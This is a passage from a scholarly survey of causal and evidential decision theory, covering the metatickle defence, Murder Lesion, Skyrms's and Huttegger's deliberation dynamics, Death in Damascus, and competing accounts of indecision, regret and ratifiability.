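The argument rests on strong assumptions. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists among them that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. The common cause must also not affect her decision rule. If the gene made people evidential theorists, two people with the same beliefs and desires could act differently because of it. According to Khan, Eells thought that the agent would regard any such influence as negligible compared with her training and whatever else had made her rational. Jeffrey had a version without common causes, in which the agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which already take into account any evidence her act could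 give her.

Lewis conceded that the defence shows a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, either because something besides their beliefs and desires influences them or because they can't tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. The smoking example supports him, because smoking is correlated with the gene only because other people don't reason as the woman does. Smoking is better by 5 with or without the craving, so if everyone reasoned like her, everyone would smoke and smoking would be no sign of the gene.

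Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is just as demanding, since a partly rational agent may be unable to work out her credences in dependency hypotheses. That reply is fair if the question is whether the ideal versions of the two theories agree, but Lewis's partly rational agent still has no evidential advice that a causal theorist could accept.

### How the lesion works

Murder Lesion shows why a causal theorist also has to ask what the hidden cause acts on. In Joyce's second version, shooting the king is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, so it is better than refraining only if your credence in the lesion is below 1/4, and your credence starts at 0.2. Egan specifies that the lesion makes people more likely to shoot, but not how. Joyce distinguishes four causal models of the case, which differ in whether the lesion works through your desires, bypasses them, or does both.

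Suppose the lesion works only through desires, and that 80% of people with it and 10% of people without it want the king dead as much as you do. Noticing your desire raises your credence in the lesion to 2/3, and shooting is then worth about −16.7. You should refrain, and this decision is stable, because the desire has already given you all the evidence about the lesion that shooting would.

Now suppose the lesion bypasses desires, for example by causing a spasm in the trigger finger. Your desire is then equally common with and without the lesion, so noticing it tells you nothing. In Joyce's account of deliberation, as Khan presents it, the agent revises her credence in a state by conditioning on what her acts are currently worth to her:

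P′(L) = P(L | U(shoot) = 2)

Here L is the hypothesis that you have the lesion and P′ is your revised credence. If learning that shooting is worth 2 leaves this credence at 0.2, shooting is still worth 2 at every later step. You have no further information to wait for, so shooting is the right choice. You can become certain that you will shoot without becoming more confident that you have the lesion, because your decision explains the shot without a spasm. The figure of 2/3 applied to a person who shoots for unknown reasons.

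If the lesion works in both ways, your desires give you some of the evidence and your act may still give you more. You might notice your desire, find that shooting still looks good, and then become less sure of this as you lean towards shooting. The calculation that ended with a credence of 9/28 in shooting never changed your conditional credence in the lesion given each act. It therefore treated an inclination reached by reasoning as just as good a sign of the lesion, for its strength, as an unexplained shot. Some causal models of the case justify this and others don't, so the probabilities alone don't determine whether Murder Lesion is unstable.

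### Skyrms's theorem

Eells and Jeffrey expected deliberation to bring the two rules together. Skyrms proved that no model of deliberation can guarantee this from every coherent starting point if the model is coherent and the agent's credences in the states given the acts change continuously. A model is coherent if a bettor who knows it can't offer the agent a series of bets that she considers fair but that are certain to lose her money overall. V is undefined for an act with credence 0, so the theorem concerns the limit V approaches as the agent becomes certain of what she will do.

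The proof uses the Nice Demon, who pays 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 if he predicted the act correctly. The agent begins 90% confident that she will do Act 1 and certain that the demon is right. At this point she would give a bettor, for free, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong. If her credence that the demon is wrong later rose from 0 to 0.05, she would buy the bet back for 5 cents, and she would be 5 cents poorer whether or not the demon was wrong. Coherence therefore keeps her certain that the demon is right, so V(Act 1) and V(Act 2) stay at 1 and 2 for as long as both are defined.

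Once she is certain of one act, the other has a causal value of 0, so the two rules assign different values to the act she rejects. If she settles on Act 1, they also rank the two acts differently.

Skyrms allows that this may not be decisive, because a defender could argue that suitably rational agents should never start with such credences. The proof also relies on the agent's complete trust in the demon. She can't coherently raise a credence of 0, but she could raise a very small one if she got new evidence.

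Newcomb's problem causes a different difficulty, which Skyrms had described in 1982. Let *g* be the difference between Mary's credence that box A is full given that she takes it alone and her credence that it is full given that she takes both. With her payoffs of $10 and $1,

V(A alone) − V(both) = 10*g* − 1

So the evidential rule favours one box when *g* is above 0.1 and both boxes when it is below. Skyrms assumed that *g* shrinks continuously to 0 as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose *g* = 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is her credence that she will take both boxes. At *x* = 0.5, *g* is 0.8, as it is with a predictor who is 90% reliable. One box looks better, so *x* falls, and *g* falls with it, reaching 0.1 when *x* is about 0.03. If *x* fell any further, both boxes would look better and *x* would rise. Mary therefore remains about 97% confident that she will take one box, and in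 Skyrms's words she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both only if *x* starts above about 0.97.

*Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (Eells 1984) answered with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act. As Huttegger describes it, this urgency makes her avoid indecision late in deliberation, and Eells argued that she then takes both boxes. Huttegger objects that urgency isn't part of the agent's beliefs and desires about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency by itself would favour two boxes over one. Sobel grants Eells that deliberation would eventually make the states independent of the acts, but says it still wouldn't always settle on the right act.

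### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger traces the problem to Skyrms's assumption that the correlation disappears only as the agent becomes certain of her act. In Skyrms's model, Mary stops deliberating when the two acts have equal value. But *g* is still 0.1 at that point, so her act would still be evidence about the box, and she might get that evidence by thinking more about her own attitudes. Huttegger sees no reason for a sophisticated agent to stop there.

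He therefore lets two processes run side by side. In the first, Mary becomes more confident of whichever act has the higher evidential value. In the second, which he calls the independence dynamics, her credences in the state given each act move towards each other, whatever her act credences are, and once they meet they stay together. This departs from the usual assumption that those conditional credences stay fixed during deliberation. The values of Mary's options change as follows if the two credences approach each other at the same rate:

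| Credence that A is full, given one box | Credence that A is full, given both | V(A alone) | V(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 | 6 |

Mary leans towards one box at first. After the third row she begins to move towards taking both, and she ends up certain that she will. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point, however fast either process runs, as long as the conditional credences converge to the same value.

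She ends up certain that she will take both boxes but only 50% confident that box A is empty, which is odd because she thinks the predictor is reliable. Huttegger attributes this to a simplifying assumption that the two conditional credences always add up to 1. If they can vary separately, the model leaves open what she finally believes about the box, and we can add the assumption that she becomes certain box A is empty as she becomes certain of taking both. She takes both boxes in either case because, once the state is independent of her act, doing so is better by 1 whatever she believes about the state.

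### The reply from Damascus

Khan applies the same two processes to a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing has a cost. Tereza values survival at 10 and death at 0, and going to Aleppo costs her 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let *x* be her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and *y* her credence that he is there given that she flees. Then

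V(stay) = 10*x*

V(flee) = 9 − 10*y*

Staying and fleeing are equally good when *x* + *y* = 0.9. Staying is better if the sum is higher, and fleeing is better if it is lower.

Khan assumes that *x* and *y* move towards each other by equal amounts and meet at their average. She calls this the shortest path to independence, arguing that Tereza has no reason to trust one conditional credence more than the other. But equal and opposite movements leave the sum unchanged. If Tereza thinks Death is 99% reliable, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.99. The sum stays at 1, so she becomes certain that she will stay. If the sum had been below 0.9, she would have become certain that she would flee, and if it had been exactly 0.9, her act credences would never have changed.

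Mary's choice depends on the difference between her two conditional credences, which the independence dynamics always reduces. Tereza's choice depends on the sum of hers, which the shortest path doesn't change. Khan proves this for two general classes of problem with two acts and two states. Let *a* be the value of the good outcome, *b* the value of the bad one, and *c* the value lost by fleeing or the sure gain from the second box, where *c* is no greater than *a* − *b*. In problems like Newcomb's, the acts have equal evidential value when the conditional credences differ by *c*/(*a* − *b*). In problems like Death in Damascus, they have equal value when the credences add up to (*a* − *b* − *c*)/(*a* − *b*).

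If one plots the agent's two conditional credences and her act credence as the three dimensions of a cube, the points where both acts have equal value form a plane. In Newcomb's problem, this plane is parallel to the plane where states and acts are independent, and the independence plane lies entirely on the side where taking two boxes is better. In Death in Damascus, the planes cross at right angles, so the agent can reach independence on either side of the equal-value plane. Khan expects a similar result in larger problems but hasn't investigated them.

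She concludes that the reconciliation fails here because a causal deliberator with fixed conditional credences ends up undecided. Khan gives Tereza's equilibrium credence in fleeing as 0.474, but with these payoffs and a reliability of 99% it should be about 0.449. Tereza could end up at that figure by evidential deliberation only if she started at it with *x* + *y* exactly 0.9, or if her conditional credences followed some other path at precisely the right speed.

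This comparison isn't quite even, because the evidential deliberator learns from her metatickle that her act is no evidence about Death, while the causal deliberator still treats it as strong evidence. Suppose a causal deliberator follows the shortest path too. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo always lies between *x* and *y*, which both approach 0.5. Once *x* is above 0.45, staying has the higher causal expected utility as well, so she also becomes certain that she will stay, and the two theories agree.

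However, their shared conclusion is hard to believe. Tereza is certain that she will stay and thinks Death is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus, although she began by thinking he was 99% reliable. The remedy that worked for Mary was to assume that she comes to expect what the predictor would have foreseen. If we assume the same of Tereza, she becomes confident that Death is in Damascus. Fleeing is then worth almost 9 and staying almost nothing, so her decision is unstable again. She must either give up her belief that Death is reliable or go back to changing her mind.

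### What introspection misses

Both versions of the reconciliation work only if the agent's self-knowledge removes all or nearly all of the correlation. Huttegger accepts that it may not, because an agent can believe, without being irrational, that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Suppose the predictor reads a pattern in Mary's brain that she can't detect. The pattern makes people more likely to take one box, even among those who share her beliefs and desires. After examining herself as thoroughly as she can, Mary might still be 60% confident that box A is full given that she takes it alone, and 40% confident given that she takes both. Taking one box then has an evidential value of 6 and taking both has a value of 5, so taking one is still the better choice under the evidential rule.

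With Mary's payoffs, a remaining difference of less than 0.1 would be harmless. With Nozick's sums of a thousand and a million dollars, Khan's formula puts the limit at 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. So in the original problem, the evidential theorist takes both boxes only if introspection removes almost all of the correlation.

Huttegger says that an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. Mary doesn't believe she is acting with integrity, because she thinks a hidden pattern partly causes what she does. To that extent she regards her own choice as an observer would. Huttegger limits his reconciliation to agents who do act with integrity, which he considers the most natural setting for decision theory. He contrasts this with Frank Ramsey's broader thesis that a person's present decision is never evidence *for her*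 about the past. Ramsey's thesis would make the two rules agree about Mary even if the predictor had read the hidden pattern, but would also require her to ignore a correlation she believes in.

Integrity may not be enough either. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) argues that even ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would sometimes act differently under the two rules when neither act is better in every state. He adds that they would also hope for different things under the two rules in some cases where the act is someone else's or there is no act.

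A causal theorist in Mary's position can ignore the hidden pattern, because taking both boxes is better by 1 whether or not she has it. She can't do the same in Murder Lesion. Suppose you have examined your desires and shooting is still just as strong a sign of the lesion, because the lesion also affects your inclinations in a way you can't detect. Then neither act is ratifiable, and deliberation takes you to the same undecided equilibrium as before.

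## What it is to end deliberation undecided

In Skyrms's model, you end your deliberation about shooting the king 9/28 confident that you will shoot, Johnny ends 10/99 confident that he will push the button, and the man in Damascus ends evenly divided between two cities. Each has reached a *state of indecision*, in which deliberation has ended but more than one act still has some credence. Philosophers disagree about what this state consists of and what it is worth. The usual way of calculating its value gives the wrong answer when someone can foresee what an undecided person will do.

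### Three accounts of indecision

Game theorists have long worked with *mixed decisions*, which assign probabilities to several acts instead of selecting one. Arntzenius applies the idea to Johnny, but on his unusual reading, making a mixed decision is just having certain credences in one's acts at the end of a rational deliberation. Johnny ends up with a credence of 10/99 that he will push, rather than deciding to push with that probability. Arntzenius holds this view tentatively, and says he isn't completely happy about using mixed decisions at all. He uses them because they deal naturally with decision instability and let him derive standard game theory, which gives him some hope that his proposal is close to the truth.

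A more obvious reading is that the agent hands her choice over to a chance device and sets its probabilities herself. Khan explains that Joyce treats a mixed act this way, as something an agent can choose if she has such a device, whereas in Skyrms's and Huttegger's models she has only the ordinary acts and is simply undecided. Arntzenius rejects this reading for two reasons. First, people hardly ever have a suitable device, and nobody has one built into the brain. Second, a device would change the problem. Johnny would have infinitely many options instead of two, one for each probability he could set, and advice about that problem doesn't tell him what to do when he can only push or not push. This objection is stronger than the first, since a coin or the second hand of a watch will often do as a device.

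Schwarz's *Lost Memories and Useless Coins* (2015) assumes a third account, on which indecision is a distinct mental state that causes an act, as a decision does. From the agent's point of view, the act is a matter of chance, and the chances match her inclinations. A *sub-personal* process, one that doesn't respond to her reasons, selects the act. In *CDT for reflective agents*, he calls this a kind of "reduced agency". The agent fully controls whether she is decided or undecided, but has only probabilistic control over what her body then does.

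The three accounts explain Johnny's figure of 10/99 differently. For Arntzenius, Johnny's indecision consists entirely in this figure. On the device reading, the figure reflects a setting Johnny has chosen. For Schwarz, it is Johnny's estimate of what a process inside him will do.

Ahmed objects to Arntzenius that an agent like Johnny can hardly be 90% confident of leaving the button alone if he is perfectly indifferent between pushing and not pushing, unless he has given up his agency. Schwarz replies with the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good stacks of hay. The ass could resolve to eat from one stack and would then be confident of doing so while remaining indifferent, so confidence and indifference are compatible. But the ass's confidence comes from its resolution, and Johnny needs another source because he can't resolve to leave the button alone without making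 pushing attractive again. Schwarz's sub-personal process would be one, while Arntzenius can say only that 10/99 is the credence at which the two acts are equally good.

### The value of being undecided

Skyrms values a state of indecision at its status quo value, which is the average of the acts' values weighted by how likely the agent thinks he is to perform each one. Schwarz argues that this average isn't always correct. Suppose the man in Damascus values death at −10 and survival at 0. If he is evenly undecided, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to either city is worth −5 and the average is also −5.

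Suppose Death can also foresee where an undecided man will end up. If the man stays undecided, he is certain to die, so being undecided is worth −10. But he still doesn't know where Death is waiting, because he doesn't know where he will go. If he decided on Aleppo, he would have an even chance of survival. Each city is therefore still worth −5, which is better than staying undecided, so his indecision is unstable.

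Death doesn't need supernatural powers to predict how the man's indecision will end, because the process that ends it only has to seem random to the man. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Death can't predict a truly random coin but can predict a choice based on pseudorandomness. A process in the man's brain might well be predictable too.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) traces the error to a mistake about conditional bets. Suppose an animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a coin to decide whether they will be both cats or both dogs. You and a friend each stake $100 on Tim's species. The bet is fair, so either side is worth $0 to you. Your friend then suggests that you bet on Tim being a dog if Tom is a cat, and on Tim being a cat if Tom is a dog. The average value of the two bets is still $0, but you are certain to lose $100,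 because Tom's species determines which bet you make and Tim is always the same species as Tom.

An undecided agent is in a similar position if her act is correlated with the state of the world. What she should expect to get is

Σ P(A) U(A|A)

whereas the status quo value is

Σ P(A) U(A)

Plommer's formula values each act on the supposition that the agent ends up doing it. Averaging instead uses her overall credences in the dependency hypotheses to value each act, as if her act told her nothing about which hypothesis was true. But Skyrms's agent treats her act as evidence when she revises those credences, so it is hard to justify ignoring that evidence when she works out what she can expect.

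The difference can be large. Suppose a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw the agent would not open, and she gets an extra $10 for opening box A. If she is 11/20 confident that she will open A, she is 9/20 confident that the $100 is in it, so opening either box has an expected value of $55. Averaging values her indecision at $55 too. But if the host foresaw which box she would actually open, she will never get the $100. She will get $10 if she ends up opening A and nothing if she ends up opening B, so being undecided is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50.

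Plommer proves that this happens in every problem with two unratifiable acts and two states, provided that the agent's credences in the states given each act don't depend on how she comes to do it. Let *p* be her credence that she will do A. Then

U(A) = *p* U(A|A) + (1 − *p*) U(A|B)

Value of being undecided = *p* U(A|A) + (1 − *p*) U(B|B)

A is better than being undecided by (1 − *p*)[U(A|B) − U(B|B)]. This is positive because B is unratifiable, meaning that A looks better than B on the supposition that she does B. By the same reasoning, B is better than being undecided.

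Changing the probabilities slightly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent has settled on opening A with probability *p* and considers switching to *q*. Plommer assumes that raising the probability of A never turns an opening of A into an opening of B. The switch then changes her act with probability |*p* − *q*|, and whenever it does, she finds the $100 because the host expected the other act. Choosing *q* is therefore worth 10*q* + 100|*p* − *q*|. If *p* is 11/20, keeping it is worth 5.5, less than any other choice available to her. Switching to 0.6 is worth 11, and opening either box for certain is worth 55.

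Averaging gives the right answer if the host can foresee only her probabilities. In Plommer's version of this case, the host puts the $100 in B if her probability of opening A is above 11/20, and in A if it is below. If it is exactly 11/20, he uses a chance device that puts the money in A with probability 9/20. Each box is then worth $55. Being undecided is also worth $55, because the box she ends up opening gives no further evidence about where the money is.

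Johnny's case could be read either way. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 whenever he pushes, even out of indecision, his equilibrium is worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, and either act is worth 0. An objector might say that only his inclination is evidence about his mental health, and that what he ends up doing is no more informative than a coin toss. Plommer replies that this contradicts the description of the case, in which pushing is strong evidence of psychopathy and not pushing is evidence against it. Plommer is right about the case as described, but a defender of Arntzenius could describe a slightly different one, in which the 0.9 figure applies only to people who firmly decide to push. The value of Johnny's indecision then depends on whether the evidence of psychopathy is his inclination or his movement.

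When both acts are ratifiable, averaging their expected values undervalues indecision. The Nice Demon pays 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, but only if he predicted that act. An agent who is 2/3 confident that she will do Act 1 values each act at 2/3, so the average is also 2/3. But if the demon also foresees which act her indecision will lead to, she will be paid either way, and her expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3.

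*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a more damaging example. An agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulated agent did not take, or in a random box if the simulated agent declined. Suppose the simulated agent is an exact copy whose indecision always ends in the same act as hers. If she is evenly undecided between the boxes, opening either has an expected value of $1.50 − $1 = $0.50, and declining is worth $0. This is her only equilibrium, and its value is $0.50 if we average the values of the acts she is undecided between. But she will certainly open the empty box and lose her dollar. Declining would be the best policy, but it isn't ratifiable, because if she supposes that she declines, the $3 is in a random box and opening one is worth $0.50.

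### An equilibrium that is not stable

Arntzenius used Brouwer's theorem to show that a continuous update rule always has an equilibrium, meaning credences that the rule leaves unchanged. Schwarz's example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with those credences would rather stay undecided than choose one of the acts. The two conditions coincide when indecision is valued by averaging, as Skyrms does, but not when Death can foresee how indecision will end.

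Nash dynamics shows how they separate. Suppose the man in Damascus is evenly undecided, and we replace the status quo value of −5 in the formula with −10, the true value of his indecision. Each city is now better than his present state by 5, so his new credence in going to Aleppo is

(0.5*k* + 5)/(*k* + 10) = 0.5

The rule leaves his credences as they are, although he would prefer either city to remaining undecided. He can't become more confident of both cities at once.

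In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow argues that there is still an equilibrium and that the real trouble comes from counting indecision as an option. If it is an option, the man's choices look like this:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Decide on Damascus | 0 | −10 |
| Be undecided | −10 | −10 |

The only equilibrium gives a credence of 1/2 to each city and 0 to being undecided. But having a credence of 1/2 in each city seems to be what being undecided is. The theory would then both require the agent to end up undecided and forbid it, which Gallow considers a contradiction. He concludes that a deliberational causal theorist shouldn't treat indecision as an option. He dislikes the theory partly because its verdict on indecision changes so much depending on whether indecision counts as an option.

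Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but says it may still be the solution to a decision problem. He thinks any theory that allows this must take account of the possibility that someone punishes indecision, either directly or by foreseeing how it will end. Gallow's credences are an equilibrium only if the value of being undecided is the average of the values of the two cities. Schwarz rejects that valuation, so he doesn't recommend the equilibrium and sees no contradiction.

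This answer avoids the contradiction by giving up the requirement to be undecided, but it leaves the man with no recommendation, since neither city is ratifiable. If the theorist follows Gallow and keeps indecision off the list of options, the theory does recommend an end state, but it doesn't account for what he will lose by being in it.

Plommer suggests a way to keep the equilibrium credences without claiming that indecision is worth having. As the Mean Demon case showed, an agent who knows that she maximises causal expected utility, and has nothing more to learn, must already have those credences. Plommer takes an argument of this kind from Joyce and concludes that Arntzenius is right about which credences an agent should have when deliberation ends, but gives the wrong reason for them.

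Joyce adds that every act, pure or mixed, is then permissible. Plommer accepts this only for the pure acts, because a mixed act is worth less than either pure act when the predictor can foresee its outcome. Plommer infers that ratifiability can't be a requirement of rational choice, because no decision of any kind is ratifiable in these cases and nobody can be required to do the impossible.

### Punishing the undecided

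Schwarz makes his example more vivid by supposing that Death foresees straight decisions only 60% of the time but always foresees how indecision will end:

| The man's state | What he expects | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on Aleppo | −6 | Damascus, −4 |
| Decided on Damascus | −6 | Aleppo, −4 |
| Evenly undecided | −10 | Either city, −5 |

He always has a better alternative, so nothing he can do is stable.

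The continuity assumption rules out some cases that look similar. In a footnote, Arntzenius uses it to exclude a case in which a perfect predictor gives a large reward to anyone who ends deliberation uncertain of her act, and nothing to anyone who ends it certain. This case violates continuity because the slightest doubt would make the reward jump.

The footnote doesn't exclude the Death who foresees everything. That Death responds to where the man goes, so the man's credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo always equals his credence that he will go there, and nothing jumps. The version with 60% accuracy does have a jump, because the man's slightest doubt makes Death infallible. But we can remove it by letting Death's accuracy rise gradually from 60% when the man is certain of his destination to 100% when he is evenly undecided.

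There is still no stable state. Death is right at least 60% of the time, so the man can never expect more than −6. His credences that Death is in Aleppo and in Damascus add up to 1, so at least one city is always worth −5 or more. By his present credences, he would do better to go to that city, whatever state he is in.

On Arntzenius's account, no process turns indecision into an act, so an undecided man might hope to leave Death nothing to foresee. Schwarz responds with a case in which uncertainty itself is punished. Death predicts acts with 60% accuracy, and his sister immediately kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure what he will do. Schwarz thinks the man should probably just choose one of the cities, although neither choice is ratifiable.

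As described, the sister falls under the footnote, because he is safe from her only if he is completely certain. Suppose instead that her chance of striking rises smoothly from 0 when he is certain to 1 when he is evenly undecided. Brouwer's theorem now applies, so there is an equilibrium, but in it he is evenly undecided and she always kills him. Her threat depends on his credences and not on the city he goes to, so it lowers the value of both cities equally and doesn't affect how they compare. If he were certain of going to either city, he would have a 40% chance of survival.

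So Arntzenius's restriction doesn't rule out every penalty for being undecided. Continuity guarantees an equilibrium, but not one that a sensible person would want to reach. Arntzenius's further requirement that an ideally rational agent be in the best equilibrium doesn't help, because this equilibrium is the only one.

### When nothing is stable

A problem can lack a stable solution even without a predictor. In Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. Getting home is worth 1 to her, while taking the first exit, which leads to a disastrous area, or taking neither and staying at a motel is worth 0. She can't tell the exits apart and will make the same decision at each. If she decides to turn off, she can infer that she is at the first exit, where she should drive on. If she decides to drive on, she may well be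 at the second, where she should turn off.

She could toss a fair coin at each exit, which would get her home a quarter of the time. On Schwarz's assumptions, she should then be 3/4 confident that she is at the first exit, because half the time the coin takes her off the road there and she never reaches the second. Driving on this time would get her home if she is at the first exit and the coin turns her off at the next, which has a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. (Schwarz gives 1/2, but the error doesn't affect his point.) So she would rather not toss the coin. He finds the same for a coin with any bias. These results depend on a disputed way of dividing her credence between the exits, and in *Lost Memories and Useless Coins* he shows that other ways lead to different solutions. At least one version there has stable states of indecision.

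Schwarz listed four possible verdicts for problems where nothing is stable: a dilemma, silence, indeterminacy or a fallback rule. He isn't sure which is right, but he is tempted to say that the man who faces the 60% Death should make a straight choice, and that it doesn't matter which city he chooses. The man will think that the other city would have given him a 60% chance of survival, but he also knows that he would have thought the same about this one if he had chosen the other.

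Only a fallback rule supports this advice, since the other verdicts do not distinguish a 40% chance of survival from certain death. The rule could compare what the man expects in each state, which is −6 if he makes a straight choice and −10 if he remains undecided. But these are evidential values, which a causal theorist had reason to distrust in the case of the black and white boxes. She could instead compare how far each state falls short of its best alternative. A straight choice falls short by 2 and evenly split indecision by 5, so the man should again choose a city.

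Schwarz notes that this reasoning may also apply when a ratifiable option exists. In Dionysos in Damascus, being evenly undecided between Aleppo and Damascus seemed to offer an escape from torture in Homs. But if Dionysos is infallible and can foresee how indecision will end, being undecided is worth −1 and each of the two cities is worth −0.5, so indecision isn't stable.

Schwarz thinks that going to Homs may be the only equilibrium, and says that any stable state of indecision would leave the man at least 60% inclined towards Homs. Such a state exists when the man is 19/29 (about 66%) inclined towards Homs and evenly divided between the other two cities. All three cities are then worth about −16.6, and being undecided is worth about −13.4. Advising him to remain undecided in this way is hardly better than advising him to go to Homs.

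The man could defend going to Aleppo as he defended a straight choice against Death. The alternative is much worse, and his reason for preferring Damascus would count equally against Damascus if he chose it. If this defense excuses an unratifiable choice when no option is stable, it is hard to see why it should fail merely because being tortured in Homs is stable.

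## How an undecided agent comes to act

Even if Johnny is undecided, he will either push the button or leave it alone. At the end of Skyrms's process, when he is 10/99 confident that he will push, each act is worth 0 to him, so he can't choose between them by comparing their values. Joyce, Arntzenius and Armendt agree that the acts tie at this point, but disagree about whether he has to reach the tie before he acts and what he may do once he has.

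### Picking from equilibrium

Joyce presented his answer in 2009 and published it in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). He distinguishes valuing an act from being entitled to act on that value. An agent should always value her acts by their causal expected utility on her present credences. Egan assumes that causal decision theory also tells her to do whatever currently comes out best. Joyce denies this and sets two conditions that she must meet before she acts on her evaluations:

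- *Full Information*: her credences take in all the evidence available to her that is relevant to what her acts are likely to cause. Evidence is relevant if taking it in would change the causal expected utility of some act open to her.
- *Belief in Rationality*: her evaluations are consistent with a high level of confidence that she will do an act with maximal expected utility.

In his first version of Murder Lesion, where shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it, you start out 30% confident that you have the lesion and 28% confident that you will shoot. Shooting then has an expected value of 4, but you are not permitted to act on that estimate. Your preference for shooting is evidence that you will shoot, and therefore that you have the lesion, and you haven't taken that evidence into account. You also can't be confident that you will do what is best, since you are only 28%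 confident that you will shoot.

Belief in Rationality is the weaker condition in some cases. Suppose Johnny is 11% confident that he will push the button. Pushing is then worth −0.89, so refraining is the only best act, and he is 89% confident that he will refrain. If 89% is high enough, he satisfies Belief in Rationality without being in equilibrium, and he may refrain, as Egan says he should. Only Full Information rules this out. When Johnny learns that refraining is better, he becomes more confident that he will refrain, which makes pushing look better, and he has more to learn until the two acts tie.

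In equilibrium, an agent meets both conditions. The acts to which she still gives positive credence are equally good, and learning this gives her no reason to revise her credences. She is also certain to do a best act, because all of these acts are best. Joyce concludes that she may do any of them. She *picks* one, meaning that she does it without judging it better than the others.

### Foreseen regret

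An agent who picks in such a case will wish she had picked differently, and she can foresee this before she picks. In the first version of Murder Lesion, her equilibrium credence in the lesion is 1/2 and shooting is worth 0. If she picks shooting and takes that into account, her credence rises to 0.75 and shooting is worth −5. If she picks refraining, it falls to 0.125 and shooting would have been worth 7.5.

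Joyce considers two principles that might rule out such a choice:

- *No Regrets (strong)*: it is irrational to choose an act that you can foresee regretting.
- *No Regrets (weak)*: it is irrational to choose such an act when some other option would leave you without regret.

He rejects the strong principle, which would leave you with no rational choice. Only the weak principle is compatible with his answer to Murder Lesion. You would regret either act in that case, so the weak principle forbids neither.

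On this view, someone in equilibrium has already taken the grounds for regret into account, and a further requirement of ratifiability would count the same consideration twice. The arithmetic of Johnny's case makes the charge clearer. For two acts A and B,

U(A) = P(A) U(A|A) + P(B) U(A|B)

so the value of pushing in equilibrium is

10/99 × (−89) + 89/99 × 10 = 0

If we suppose that Johnny pushes, pushing is worth −89, which is the only reason it fails the ratifiability test. But the −89 is already in the sum that makes pushing worth 0, where its contribution exactly cancels that of the 10. Someone who agrees that pushing is worth 0 and then rejects it because of the −89 seems to count that figure twice.

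A ratificationist can answer that she uses it only once, with a different weight. The weight of 10/99 is Johnny's credence that he will push. If he does push, that credence becomes 1, and she thinks an act should be judged by the credences the agent would have if he did it. Joyce can reply that Johnny doesn't have those credences when he chooses. Rabinowicz and Jeffrey had the same disagreement about whether to use the credences from before or after a choice, and the charge of double counting presupposes Joyce's side of it.

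Joyce also argues that if the lesion causally affects how people pick, you will regret whatever you do, however you come to do it, and he finds a ban on regret implausible in that situation. If the lesion is only correlated with how people pick, he says that what you learn from your pick is irrelevant to what you should do, because you would be reasoning backwards from your act to something that didn't cause it. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Full Information, under which evidence is relevant whenever it would change the value of an act. Learning that you have picked shooting lowers the value of shooting from 0 to −5, whatever the source of the correlation. Joyce would do better to say that this evidence comes too late, since you can't have it until you have picked.

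The weak principle also causes trouble in the shell game. An agent can reach an equilibrium in which she is evenly undecided between G and H, and picking either gets her $9. She would regret either choice, since the other shell would have paid a dollar more. She wouldn't regret picking F, which pays $1 when the other shells are empty. The weak principle therefore forbids G and H and leaves her with F. Anyone who thinks she may pick G or H at this equilibrium has to give up the weak principle as well, or restrict it to problems without an equilibrium of this kind.

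Arntzenius takes foreseeable regret much more seriously. He starts from the principle that rationality rules out predictable regret about one's own decisions, which he calls Piaf's maxim after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". Johnny violates it whether he decides to push or decides not to. Arntzenius avoids this by identifying Johnny's decision with his credences at the end of deliberation. If Johnny is 10/99 confident that he will push, that gives him no reason to change his credence, so he has nothing to regret. The theory applies only to these credences, so it counts whatever Johnny then does as neither rational nor irrational.

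But an undecided agent still has to act. Plommer objects that regret returns at that point, because an agent who finds herself opening one box will expect the predictor to have put the money in the other. Johnny is in the same position if he sees his finger moving towards the button. Arntzenius could reply that the maxim covers only decisions, not what happens afterwards. That reply fits the maxim's wording, but his original complaint was that Johnny, having decided to push the button, would want to stop before he had done it, and Johnny would also want to stop if he saw his finger moving.

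### Acting before the tie

Armendt rejects the equilibrium requirement and calls his view unadorned causal decision theory. On this view, the agent may act on her current credences whenever she stops deliberating, whether because she is tired, has other things to do, has been interrupted or has reached equilibrium. No single act is therefore right for everyone who faces the problem.

Joyce's second version of Murder Lesion, in which shooting is better than refraining only if your credence in the lesion is below 1/4, separates the three positions:

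| Your credence in the lesion when you stop | Armendt | Joyce | Arntzenius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, before you consider what you will do | Shoot | Go on deliberating, if it is free | Your credences are irrational |
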